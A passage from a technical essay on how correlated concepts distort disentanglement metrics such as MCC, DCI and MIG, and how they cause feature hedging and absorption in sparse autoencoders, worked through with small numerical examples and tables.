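By symmetry, this is also the correlation between Z₃ and F₃. If the matching were swapped, so that Z₂ went with F₃, the numerator would be e + r. That is never larger in absolute value, because (1 + er) − (e + r) = (1 − e)(1 − r) and (1 + er) + (e + r) = (1 + e)(1 + r), and neither product can be negative. So each factor goes with the feature that weights it more, and

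MCC = ⅓ · [1 + 2(1 + er) / √(1 + e² + 2er)].

The table evaluates this formula for two amounts of mixing.

| Correlation r | MCC at e = 0.5 | MCC at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.953 | 0.482 |
| −0.5 | 0.911 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.930 | 0.805 |
| 0.5 | 0.963 | 0.911 |
| 0.9 | 0.993 | 0.983 |

A clean set of features scores 1 in every row. At e = 0.5, the gap between clean and mixed features shrinks from 0.070 to 0.007 as r rises from 0 to 0.9, and ordinary differences between training runs could hide the remaining gap. The problem is worse at e = 1 (right-hand column), where F₂ and F₃ are both Z₂ + Z₃. No method could recover Z₂ or Z₃ exactly from these features, yet MCC reaches 0.983 at r = 0.9.

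When a positive correlation makes Z₂ and Z₃ nearly coincide, adding some Z₃ to a feature for Z₂ hardly changes the feature's values, except on the few samples where the two factors differ.

As r goes from 0 to −1, MCC first falls and then rises. It is lowest at r = −e, where the correlation between Z₂ and F₂ is √(1 − e²). This follows from treating Z₂ and Z₃ as unit vectors, with r as the cosine of the angle between them. F₂ is then Z₂ plus a vector of length e in the direction of Z₃. The added vector turns F₂ furthest from Z₂ when it is at a right angle to F₂, which means that F₂ and Z₃ are uncorrelated. Their covariance is r + e, so this happens at r = −e. When e = 0.5 and r = −0.5, for example, MCC is at its lowest, but an evaluator who looked for mixing by correlating F₂ with Z₃ would find no correlation, even though Z₃ contributes half as much to F₂ as Z₂ does.

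As r approaches −1, MCC returns to 1 for any e below 1. At e = 1, it falls to ⅓ instead, because Z₂ and Z₃ cancel out and the correlation of their sum with each of them goes to 0.

Joshi and colleagues find the same inflation in simulations with up to 20 factors, where random matrices mix every factor into every feature. At high positive correlations, the mixed features score nearly as well as clean ones, and the bias grows with the number of factors. They control the mixing through the matrix's condition number, the ratio of the most it stretches any direction to the least. This is an imperfect measure of mixing because the sum-and-difference features (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2 mix the two concepts completely but have a condition number of 1, the value meant to indicate no mixing.

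For any e below 1, R² is 1 at every value of r because the mixture is invertible, which is why Joshi and colleagues prefer it for correlated data. Clean features also score 1, so R² cannot detect the mixing. Correlation does affect R² once the features lose information. At e = 1, the regression can predict Z₂ and Z₃ only from their sum, and the average R² over the three factors is (2 + r)/3, which rises from 0.67 to 0.97 as r goes from 0 to 0.9.

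### Why DCI errs in the other direction

DCI penalizes mixed features more than MCC does. In the three-factor example, a linear probe recovers Z₂ as (F₂ − eF₃)/(1 − e²), whatever the correlation between the factors. F₂ therefore has importances for Z₂ and Z₃ in the ratio 1 to e. At e = 0.5, these shares are two thirds and one third, which gives F₂ a disentanglement score of 0.42. The correlation used in MCC for the same feature is 0.89 when r = 0.

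When the mixing involves many factors, importance spreads over all of them and DCI disentanglement falls almost to zero. In the simulations with ten factors, this happened even at moderate condition numbers. Joshi and colleagues call this a false negative, because a representation from which a linear map can recover every factor scores about the same as one that contains no information about the factors. That label seems harsh, since a measure of disentanglement should be low for entangled features, and an evaluator could distinguish the two cases by also checking informativeness.

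Separate but noisy features give a clearer false negative. Suppose two factors have correlation 0.8, and each of two features is a different factor plus independent noise with a tenth of the factor's variance. Neither feature mixes the factors, and each correlates with its own factor at 0.95. But the best linear probe for the first factor also uses the second feature, for the same reason that a sentiment probe puts weight on science. The formula for the probe's weights gives the two features importances in the ratio 0.85 to 0.15, so DCI disentanglement is 0.39, whereas it would be 1 if the factors were uncorrelated. Correlation among the factors can therefore lower DCI for separate features, as well as raise MCC for mixed ones.

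The mutual information gap (MIG) has a similar bias. For each factor, MIG takes the two features that share the most information with it, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's entropy. Sepliarskaia and colleagues examined five metrics and judged that only MIG gives high scores to all representations with the property it measures and low scores to all others. But their argument for the high scores assumes that each factor shares almost no information with any feature except its own. If the factors correlate, this is false even for a perfect encoder, since the feature for one factor is informative about the other. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, MIG for perfectly separated features fell from about 0.8 with uncorrelated factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99.

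### Dropped factors and surplus features

Joshi and colleagues say a metric should have four properties. Its score should not depend on how the factors are correlated. The score should change when a representation drops a non-redundant factor, but not when the representation gains features that leave its relation to the factors unchanged. It should also be close to zero for noise. The metrics they evaluate include T-MEX, a recent metric that measures how selectively features respond to interventions on factors.

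| Metric | Unaffected by correlation | Notices dropped factors | Unaffected by extra features | Near zero for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | no | no | no | no |
| R² | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | no | partly |
| MIG | no | no | no | partly |
| T-MEX | partly | no | no | partly |

To test the second property, they kept some of ten factors perfectly and discarded the rest. MCC was 1.0 no matter how many factors were missing, even when only one remained. This failure occurs because their implementation averages only over matched pairs, which leaves out missing factors. Dividing by the total number of factors, as in the formula above, would give 0.1 when one factor out of ten remained.

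R² fell in proportion to the number of factors kept only when the factors were independent. If a representation keeps Z₂ and drops Z₃, and their correlation is 0.9, a regression on Z₂ still explains 81% of the variance of Z₃, so the average R² is 0.905 instead of 0.5. This contradicts the "yes" for R² in the table, at least if the requirement applies to every encoder, as Joshi and colleagues state it.

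DCI disentanglement provably approaches 1 with enough data when the remaining features are clean, because a factor that no feature predicts has no importance and so no weight. In the simulation, however, the score declined steadily as factors disappeared. One possible reason is that probes fitted to a finite sample still assign some importance to features that predict nothing.

Dropping a factor is harmless if the other factors determine it. R² and DCI did not penalise the omission when one factor was the cube of another, but every metric did when a factor depended jointly on two others.

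For the third property, Joshi and colleagues increased the number of features while keeping five independent factors. This is directly relevant to SAEs, which have large dictionaries. The metrics still separated entangled from disentangled encoders when there were twice as many features as factors, but they became less reliable as more features were added. For an encoder that mixes all factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 at 1.5 features per factor to about 0.80 at ten, although every feature still mixed all five factors.

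The high score probably reflects how the probes select features, not any separation in the features themselves. Any five of these features are normally enough to reconstruct all five factors exactly. With 50 features available and a penalty that favours using few of them, probes for different factors can use different sets of features, so each feature appears to predict a single factor.

MCC failed in the opposite way on encoders that represent each factor by several features. For example, an angle z might appear as sin z and cos z, which together determine it. MCC compares the angle with only one of them, so the correlation is imperfect. As the number of features per factor grew from two to ten, with each feature covering a narrower range of the factor's values, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 even though the features still determined every factor. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that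 an angle can be better represented in two dimensions, since a single number has to jump where the circle closes. Some language models arrange weekdays in a circle, which one-to-one matching would count as a defect.

### Scores for pure noise

The fourth property concerns features that are random numbers, unrelated to any factor. In a finite sample their correlations with a factor are not exactly zero but scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC selects the best match, so it picks up the largest of these accidents. Joshi and colleagues show that when features greatly outnumber factors, the expected score is at least roughly

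√(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. They also report an MCC of 0.83 for noise with half as many features as samples and as many factors as features. From a grid of such tests they conclude that the ratio m/n governs the score, and that MCC is unreliable once the ratio exceeds about 0.1. They warn that interpretability work is often far above this threshold, since a language model may have 4,096 activations in a layer and an evaluation only a few hundred samples.

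Their formula does not support the rule. It depends on the number of samples and only weakly on the number of features:

| Features m | Samples n | Ratio m/n | √(2 log m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 |
| 65,000 | 100 | 650 | 0.47 |

In the top three rows, the ratio is constant but the value falls by a factor of nearly six. With 4,096 features and 500 samples, the ratio is 16 times higher than in those rows, yet the value is only 0.18. Noise is a serious problem when scoring a large SAE on 100 examples, but much less so with several thousand.

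The bounds that Joshi and colleagues list beside their results imply the sample sizes. The bound beside 0.83 is 0.48, which with a ratio of 0.5 implies ten features and 20 samples. The other bounds also fit ten features, with 100, 50 and 10 samples. The most striking figure, 0.83, therefore seems to come from a test on 20 samples, fewer than the minimum of 50 in their stated range, so it is weak evidence about a test on 500.

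A score of 0.83 is surprisingly high even for 20 samples. For normally distributed data, the largest of ten chance correlations is typically about 0.42 with 20 samples, and one-to-one matching cannot score higher on average than choosing the largest correlation for every factor. The reported score is about twice what this exact distribution implies, so it cannot be explained by approximations that become loose in small samples, which is how Joshi and colleagues explain the gap between their results and the bound. Either the sample was smaller than 20 or something else in the procedure raised the score.

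The other metrics are less vulnerable. R² stayed near zero because it measures predictions on held-out data, where chance correlations don't improve them. DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated when there were many features per sample, because its probes occasionally select a noise feature.

### From constructed encoders to trained ones

Joshi and colleagues built all their encoders by hand, so they can attribute every change in a score to the metric, but they can't show how often trained featurizers produce the troublesome mixtures. Träuble and colleagues found some evidence that training does produce them, though only in small image models with ten code dimensions. Joshi and colleagues' simulations also give every pair of factors the same correlation, which rules out strongly negative values. With ten factors, for instance, r cannot be below −0.11.

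The study does not cover discrete factors, but most concepts in interpretability have yes-or-no labels. The derivation for MCC still applies to these labels because it uses only variances and covariances. If two balanced labels have a correlation of 0.9, features that mix them with e = 0.5 score 0.993, as before. The results for R² and DCI are harder to transfer because labels are usually predicted with a classifier, which has its own measures of error and importance. SAE features differ even more from these linear mixtures because they are zero on most inputs and never negative.

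## What a disentangled feature should be when concepts depend on one another

When factors are independent, each should ideally have one feature that carries no information about the other factors. This is impossible when concepts depend on one another. In the fruit images, for example, type and colour are related, so even a perfect feature for type carries information about colour. Evaluators therefore need another definition of a good feature, and the right one depends on why the concepts are related.

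### Four sources of dependence

| Source | Example | What happens if someone changes one concept |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed sampling | A researcher collects mostly positive sentences about science. | The other concept stays the same. |
| Common cause | Texts about winter often mention both snow and gloves. | The other concept stays the same. |
| Causation | Heating a piece of metal changes its colour. | Heating changes the colour, but painting the metal does not change its temperature. |
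| Definition or law | Every dog is an animal. | Adding a dog to a story without animals also adds an animal. |

In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) call variables disentangled if one can change each without affecting the others. Temperature and colour are not disentangled in this sense, and neither are "dog" and "animal". They note that disentangled variables may still correlate through a shared cause, which can include sampling bias. This treats sampling bias like any other common cause, although a researcher can remove a sampling skew by collecting different data, whereas a common cause will produce a correlation in any natural sample.

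### Four quantities, two degrees of freedom

Joshi and colleagues illustrate dependence by law with an electrical circuit. Sensors measure the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V, which obey

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR.

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the material's resistance changes with temperature. Suppose R₀ is 100 ohms at 20°C and α is 0.004 per degree. At 70°C the resistance is then 120 ohms, and a current of 0.5 amperes requires 60 volts.

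The effective dimensionality of a set of factors is the number of factors minus the number of independent constraints on them, which here is 4 − 2 = 2. Correlation alone does not reduce it. If a thermostat made temperature and current correlate, both could still vary, so the effective dimensionality would remain 2.

As long as current flows, any pair of the four quantities except temperature and resistance determines the other two. A featurizer that returns temperature and current therefore preserves the same information as one that returns resistance and voltage, or one that returns all four. To score these featurizers, an evaluator has to choose a list of factors. A voltage feature looks entangled if the factors are temperature and current, because voltage depends on both, while a current feature looks entangled if they are resistance and voltage, because I = V/R.

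The features are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which list is right. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task. For example, someone checking for overheating needs the temperature, while someone choosing a battery needs the voltage.

### Testing four criteria on "dog" and "animal"

Suppose 60% of the texts in a collection mention no animal, 30% mention only animals other than dogs, and 10% mention a dog. Let feature a be 1 exactly when a text mentions an animal, and let feature d be 1 exactly when it mentions a dog. Each feature matches its concept perfectly, so a sound criterion should accept both.

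Requiring features to be statistically independent rules out a and d, which have a correlation of 0.41. It also rules out every other pair of yes-or-no features that both vary, because such features can be independent only if all four combinations of their values occur, and three kinds of text can produce at most three. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, object that standard methods conflate disentangled features with statistically independent ones.

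**No further information about other concepts.** Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, propose that a feature f for a concept Y should satisfy

I(f; other concepts | Y) = 0.

The left side is the information that f gives about the other concepts to someone who already knows Y. Both features pass. Someone who knows that a text mentions an animal learns nothing more from a about whether it mentions a dog, and someone who knows whether a text mentions a dog learns nothing more from d. If an evaluator mistook d for the animal feature, d would fail, because it separates texts that mention dogs from other texts that mention animals.

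This criterion also gives sensible results for the earlier examples. The separate but noisy features that got a DCI disentanglement score of only 0.39 meet it, and the even mixture of sentiment and science fails it unless the two concepts are completely correlated. A feature that never changes would meet it too, so Almudévar and Ortega also require a feature to contain all the information about its own concept.

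Roth and colleagues suggest replacing independence with factorised support. This means that if two features each take certain values, every combination of those values should be possible, however rare. In their example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible. Factorised support is a weaker requirement than independence, so correlated features can also meet it.

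To train for this property, they list every combination of the values that two features take in a batch of examples. They measure the distance from each combination to the nearest real example, and training reduces the largest of these distances. They apply the method to pairs of features because no dataset of realistic size would contain every combination of many features. In experiments with more than 20,000 models, the method improved DCI disentanglement by up to 61% relative to standard methods.

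Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, derived the same condition from a causal definition of disentanglement. They proved that disentangled features must satisfy it even when an unobserved common cause makes them correlate, provided that the cause does not rule out any values. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) adds theoretical support with results that allow dependent factors.

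But the criterion rejects a and d, since no text has d = 1 and a = 0. It suits dependence that comes from skewed samples or common causes better than dependence that comes from definitions. It also requires factors with a limited range. If sentiment and science each take only the values +1 and −1, their sum and difference can never both be at their maximum, so the criterion detects the mixing. If the factors are normally distributed, every combination of sum and difference can occur, so the criterion misses it.

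Marconato and colleagues adopt a causal definition in which a feature must stay the same when someone intervenes to change other concepts while keeping the feature's own concept fixed. Replacing a dog with a cat should change the dog feature d but not the animal feature a, and replacing a cat with a chair should change a but not d. Both features meet this definition. Replacing a dog with a chair changes both concepts, so it can't test either feature.

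The feature's own concept must stay fixed when we change other concepts. Otherwise, a perfect feature for the colour of metal would fail because heating the metal changes its colour. The main practical difficulty is making these changes. For instance, no edit can produce a text that mentions a dog but no animal.

### An experiment with adjustable dependence

Almudévar and Ortega turned their two requirements into scores. Minimality is the share of a feature's information that is about its own factor, and sufficiency is the share of a factor's information that its best feature contains.

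They tested these scores on four artificial factors. Each was a weighted average of four independent random numbers, sorted into five bins. The weights ranged from making each factor depend only on its own number to making it depend equally on all four. They built four features from the factors in a similar way, ranging from clean copies to equal mixtures, and then applied a cosine that made the features nonlinear without losing information.

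They argued that a good score should be 1 for clean features however strongly the factors depend on each other. Only minimality and sufficiency consistently behaved as they wanted. MIG, the two DCI scores for disentanglement and completeness, and SAP (which measures how far each factor depends on a single feature) fell short of 1 even when the factors were independent. At maximum dependence, MIG and SAP again fell short of 1, as did modularity (which measures whether each feature captures at most one factor) and Kim and Mnih's metric.

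At maximum dependence, every factor is an equal average of the same four numbers, so all four factors are identical and there is nothing left to separate. MIG, for example, has to be zero when all the features are equally informative. These results are less damaging than they look, because they don't show that the scores fail on factors that are merely correlated.

Almudévar and Ortega also wanted the score of a mixed feature to rise as the factors become more dependent, because more of the feature's information then concerns its own factor. Joshi and colleagues instead require that a score not change with the correlation between factors. For example, let s and t be balanced labels with values ±1, and let the feature be s + t/2. Its minimality is 0.50 when the labels are uncorrelated and 0.78 when their correlation is 0.9, although the feature has not changed. Minimality therefore has the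 same weakness as MCC. That may be acceptable for predicting how useful a feature will be on similar data, but Joshi and colleagues' requirement is better for an evaluator who wants to know how the feature depends on each factor.

Minimality did better at predicting the effects of interventions. Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets and ranked them by how well each feature withstood interventions on other factors. Minimality scores agreed with this ranking at every level of dependence between factors they tried, while most other scores agreed weakly or ranked the encoders in the opposite order.

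### Concept leakage

Features may also contain information about concepts they were not meant to represent, a problem known as concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues describe a model trained with correct labels to report the shape and size of an object in an image. In training, the object is always in the centre. At test time, it appears nearer the top-right or bottom-left corner, and a classifier tries to predict which corner from the shape and size features alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the features have leaked information about position.

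They measure leakage as the gain in average log-likelihood from the best predictor without the features to the best predictor with them. The position must come from an intervention that breaks any correlation with shape and size. Otherwise, if large objects were usually near the top right, a perfect size feature would help predict the corner and appear to leak information.

Marconato and colleagues prove that features without information about position have zero leakage. They also claim the converse, but the inequality they use doesn't imply it. Suppose positions are spread evenly over the image and a feature encodes only how far the object lies along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The feature contains information about position but doesn't help predict whether the object is closer to the top right or the bottom left. Zero leakage on one prediction task therefore doesn't show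 that a feature contains no information about position.

### Is the link in the feature or in the network?

These criteria concern what a feature detects, and researchers disagree more about what steering it should do. Mueller and colleagues treat off-target effects as failures. Their sentences vary in voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter, and the meaning of "positive" doesn't require a change of subject matter. They suggest that current featurizers may be optimizing for the wrong kind of separation. They do allow for effects that follow by definition. When they score the steering of "science", they leave out its effect on "news" and "fantasy", which are alternative values of the same concept.

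The opposing argument is that the network itself may link two concepts, in which case a faithful feature should show the link. Recent work on the geometry of representations supports the premise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. Each word i has a direction wᵢ, and the model reconstructs its presence as

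ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and the sum covers all other words. The sum is interference from those words. If words are independent, interference is noise that the model has to filter out. If they correlate, it can help, so that the presence of "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

Related words formed clear clusters when the model had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain that using the correlations requires smaller weights than keeping every word separate. The months formed a circle, as they do in some language models.

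Such arrangements seem to depend little on chance when correlations are broad. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between class directions across ten training runs of small models. The average correlation between runs was about 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs and between 0.80 and 0.92 for inputs with a global correlation.

Removing the direct correlation between two concepts may still leave them linked. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, and proved that this pattern produces a circle in word embeddings. The circle survived in embeddings of moderate dimension even after they removed every sentence containing two months. The use of many other words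 also varies with the time of year, so the months' co-occurrence with those words preserves the pattern.

The influence of co-occurrence has limits. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that simple corpus statistics explain the geometry of average representations and early training, but not in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt.

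This evidence makes links inside the network plausible, but it does not excuse every off-target effect. Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have length 1 and inner product 0.5. Adding the December direction raises the signal for Christmas by 0.5. But subtracting half the Christmas direction first gives a direction that raises December by 0.75 and leaves Christmas unchanged. Someone who wants selective control should use the corrected direction, while someone who wants to describe the network's own representation should keep the original. (With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, no correction can avoid side effects on all the others.)

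Researchers can locate the link between two concepts by editing the input. If rewriting a sentence to be more positive also makes the network represent it as more scientific, the network itself links the concepts. If only steering the positivity feature has this effect, the problem is in the feature or in how the researcher steers it.

Marconato and colleagues formalise a similar comparison, in which intervening on a concept should have the same consequences as the matching intervention on the representation. By this standard, a temperature feature that never affects the representation of colour is defective. It would still score higher than a faithful feature on an evaluation that penalises every off-target effect.

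The argument from faithfulness is weaker for sentiment and science because neither definition nor causation connects them. Mueller and colleagues found similar off-target effects whether the correlation in the SAE's training data was 0.1 or 0.9, so the correlation is probably not the main source of these effects. They could come from associations the language model learned earlier, from the SAE's decoder, or from steering too strongly.

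### Completely correlated concepts

Neither testing nor training can tell two concepts apart on data in which they always coincide. If the labels s and t are equal in every example, then s, t and (s + t)/2 all give the same training loss. Mueller and colleagues note that separating such concepts requires further assumptions, but in theory a few examples in which the concepts differ can be enough.

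Those examples have to exist, and whether they can depends on why the concepts are dependent. If every animal in a collection is a dog, adding some cats would separate the two concepts. For resistors made of one material, no reading will separate temperature from resistance, but a resistor with a different α would. Temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit are equivalent by definition, so no example could separate them, and a feature for one is also a feature for the other.

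## How correlated concepts change what a sparse autoencoder learns

If two concepts sometimes occur apart, the data contain enough information to separate them. An SAE may still merge them, because its loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, not separation. This happens in two main ways. In feature hedging, an SAE with too few features mixes a correlated concept into another concept's feature. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on inputs where a more specific feature does.

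### One feature for two concepts

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, identified hedging and studied it first in an SAE with a single feature. In the earlier collection, 60% of texts mention no animal, 30% mention only animals other than dogs, and 10% mention a dog. If the network represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular vectors of length 1, the activation h for these three groups is (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), respectively.

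Let the encoder and decoder share one direction v of length 1 (researchers call such an SAE "tied"), and leave out the biases. The SAE rebuilds h as (v·h)v, with squared error ‖h‖² − (v·h)². The average error over all texts is

0.5 − vᵀMv, where M = [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]].

The diagonal of M shows how often each concept occurs, and the other entries show how often they occur together. The best v maximises vᵀMv, so it is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, (0.5 + √0.13)/2 = 0.430. This eigenvector satisfies 0.4v₁ + 0.1v₂ = 0.430v₁, so v₂/v₁ = 0.30. The best single feature therefore gives "dog" about 30% of the weight it gives "animal".

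A clean animal feature, v = (1, 0), has an average error of 0.100, compared with 0.070 for the mixed feature. Mixing raises the error on other animals slightly, from 0 to 0.08, but lowers the error on dogs much more, from 1 to 0.45. If dogs appeared in 30% of texts and other animals in 10%, "dog" would get 85% of the weight of "animal". Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both sets of probabilities and found that a sparsity penalty did not remove the mixing.

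### How the bias and the sign of the correlation matter

Without a bias, the best feature mixes even independent concepts. If one concept occurs in 25% of inputs and another occurs independently in 20%, they occur together in 5% by chance. M therefore still has positive off-diagonal entries, and the best feature gives the second concept 62% as much weight as the first.

A decoder bias, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction, fixes this. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE with biases on these two concepts, the feature represented only the first concept. The bias contained the second at a strength of 0.2, equal to that concept's probability.

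A short calculation explains this result and predicts what correlation does. Suppose the feature equals 1 when the first concept is present and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, the SAE outputs only the bias, so the bias should contain the second concept in proportion to its probability in those inputs. When it is 1, the feature's direction has to make up any difference:

weight on second concept = P(second | first present) − P(second | first absent).

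Independence makes this zero. The table compares the formula with what Chanin and colleagues found.

| Relation | P(second), first present | P(second), first absent | Difference | Trained feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No mixing |
| Second occurs only with first | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Positive component of the second concept |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive component under a weak sparsity penalty, none under a strong one |
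| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative component |

The formula describes only the decoder's output, but the encoder also comes to mix the two concepts. Once the feature's decoder direction includes some of the second concept, the activation that gives the best reconstruction depends on whether that concept is present, so the encoder learns to detect it.

A strong sparsity penalty helps only with ordinary positive correlation, where a feature that also responds to the second concept activates when that concept occurs alone, which raises the penalty. A child concept never occurs without its parent, so a parent feature that also responds to the child causes no extra activations. Giving a concept a negative weight can only lower the feature's value, so it doesn't raise the penalty either. Negative correlations could affect a great many features, since most pairs of specialised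 subjects seldom occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a French poetry feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two features, it separated both the positively and the negatively correlated concepts perfectly. Hedging therefore requires both correlated concepts and too few features. They argue that SAEs for language models almost certainly have too few, since even very wide ones seem to miss concepts.

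### Feature absorption

A second feature doesn't solve the problem if one concept implies the other. In the animal example, an SAE with a clean feature for each concept activates the animal feature in 40% of texts and the dog feature in 10%, an average of 0.5 active features per text. If instead the dog feature adds both the "dog" and "animal" directions to the reconstruction, and the animal feature activates only for other animals, reconstruction is still perfect but the average falls to 0.4. The usual penalty on activation size also falls, from 0.50 to 0.44 if decoder directions have length 1.

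The encoder of the animal feature subtracts "dog" from "animal", so the feature's activation is 1 − 1 = 0 whenever a dog is present. Its decoder still outputs only "animal". The subtraction reduces the sparsity penalty, which adds a separate term for each active feature even though the presence of a dog already implies an animal.

In a real SAE, a feature for cities in the United States might fail to activate on New York and Detroit, which have their own features. Someone who examined only the passages that activate the general feature would not notice the missing cities.

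The two problems differ in most respects:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Relation needed | Any correlation | A child concept that implies its parent |
| Features | The correlate has no feature of its own | Both concepts have features |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Visible sign | The encoder and decoder both contain the correlate | The parent feature's encoder subtracts the child, but its decoder doesn't |

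Absorption grows with width because a wider SAE has more features for specific concepts, and each of these can replace a general feature on some inputs.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as a parent feature failing to activate on part of its child concept. Taken literally, this would include ordinary detection errors. The test in SAEBench, a widely used benchmark suite, adds a condition that excludes many of them. It uses spelling, where the labels are certain:

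1. Train a linear probe on the network's activations to detect words that start with a given letter.
2. Find the SAE features that best detect the same letter.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which those features fail.
4. Check whether another feature, whose direction overlaps with the probe's, activates in their place.

A related score measures partial absorption, in which the general feature still activates but more weakly. These scores detect missing activations, so they are not designed to detect hedging.

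Researchers don't use the word consistently. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call it absorption when an SAE represents several child concepts by one shared parent direction, which is nearly the reverse of a child feature replacing its parent. If k children are active and each differs from the parent by a component of length α, separate child features give perfect reconstruction at a sparsity cost of λk. A single parent feature costs λ plus an error of α²k. The parent is cheaper when

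λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

This threshold matched all 30 of the paper's synthetic settings, but that check mostly confirms the algebra, because it compares the losses of the two codes directly without training anything. Trained SAEs followed the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

Hedging affects the encoder and decoder in much the same way, so it would produce parallel encoder and decoder directions. Yet Zhang and colleagues also argue that hedging can't explain their results on a real model because these directions are nearly parallel, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94.

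### What the usual scores miss

The animal example shows how each problem affects precision and recall, two scores that researchers commonly report. Precision is the share of the animal feature's activations that fall on texts about animals, and recall is the share of texts about animals that activate the feature.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average active features | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
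| One feature, clean | 0.100 | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| One feature, hedged | 0.070 | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Two features, clean | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Two features, with absorption | 0 | 0.4 | 100% | 75% |

The hedged feature gives lower reconstruction error than the clean one, and sparsity does not reveal the hedging. Absorption makes activations sparser and leaves reconstruction error unchanged. Precision is perfect in every case. Recall reveals the absorption, but only if the evaluator tests the feature on dogs as well as other animals.

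None of these scores shows the hedging. Even an evaluator who knew the true direction for "animal" would find that the hedged feature has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with it. To see the hedging, an evaluator has to compare the feature's values for dogs (1.25) with its values for other animals (0.96).

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) attributes hedging, absorption and related problems to ambiguity, because sparse reconstruction alone doesn't determine how an SAE should divide meaning among its features. In these examples the problem is worse than ambiguity, because the wrong division has a lower loss than the right one.

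### Measuring hedging in a language model

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measure hedging indirectly. If a feature contains part of a concept that has no feature of its own, adding a feature for that concept should remove the part from the old feature. They train an SAE, make a copy with N = 64 extra features, and continue training both on the same text. For each original feature i, let δᵢ be the difference between its decoder directions in the two SAEs. The hedging degree is

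H = average over i of (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_random δᵢ‖),

where P_new projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and P_random does the same for 64 random directions. They use the decoder because absorption should change only the encoder of the parent feature.

They calculated this for SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging fell as the SAEs became wider but never reached zero, and it was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below. The layer made little difference.

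The random baseline may be too lenient. Activations in this model have 2,304 entries, so 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of an unrelated change (√(64/2304) = 1/6). But trained features tend to point in directions where activations vary most, and so do the changes that training makes to those features. The projection onto real features could therefore exceed the baseline without any hedging, which makes the decline with width better evidence of hedging than the failure to reach zero. The score also rises with N until there are about 250 new features, so its absolute size is hard to interpret.

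In one example of the expected pattern, Chanin and colleagues added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192 features, and the new feature came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The existing feature whose component along the new feature's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a stylesheet.

### Nested SAEs

A matryoshka SAE is designed to reduce absorption. Its features form nested groups, for example the first 128, the first 512, and so on up to the full 32,768. Training minimizes the sum of the groups' losses, so each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. This encourages the SAE to put general concepts in the inner groups. If an inner group contains the animal feature but not the dog feature, its error increases when the animal feature doesn't activate on dogs.

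But an inner group is in effect a narrow SAE, which makes it prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues propose giving each group's loss a weight βₘ:

loss = Σₘ βₘ(‖h − ĥₘ‖² + λSₘ),

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from group m and Sₘ is its sparsity penalty. In a parent feature's encoder, hedging adds a positive amount of the child and absorption adds a negative amount, so a suitable weight could make them cancel.

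One experiment used a parent concept and three child concepts, each present in 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The inner group had a single feature. With no weight on the inner loss, the parent feature showed absorption, and with a very high weight it showed hedging. A weight of 0.25 left almost no mixing between the parent and child concepts. When the children occurred with probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best value, 0.17, the parent feature still included part of the most common child concept and subtracted part of the rarest.

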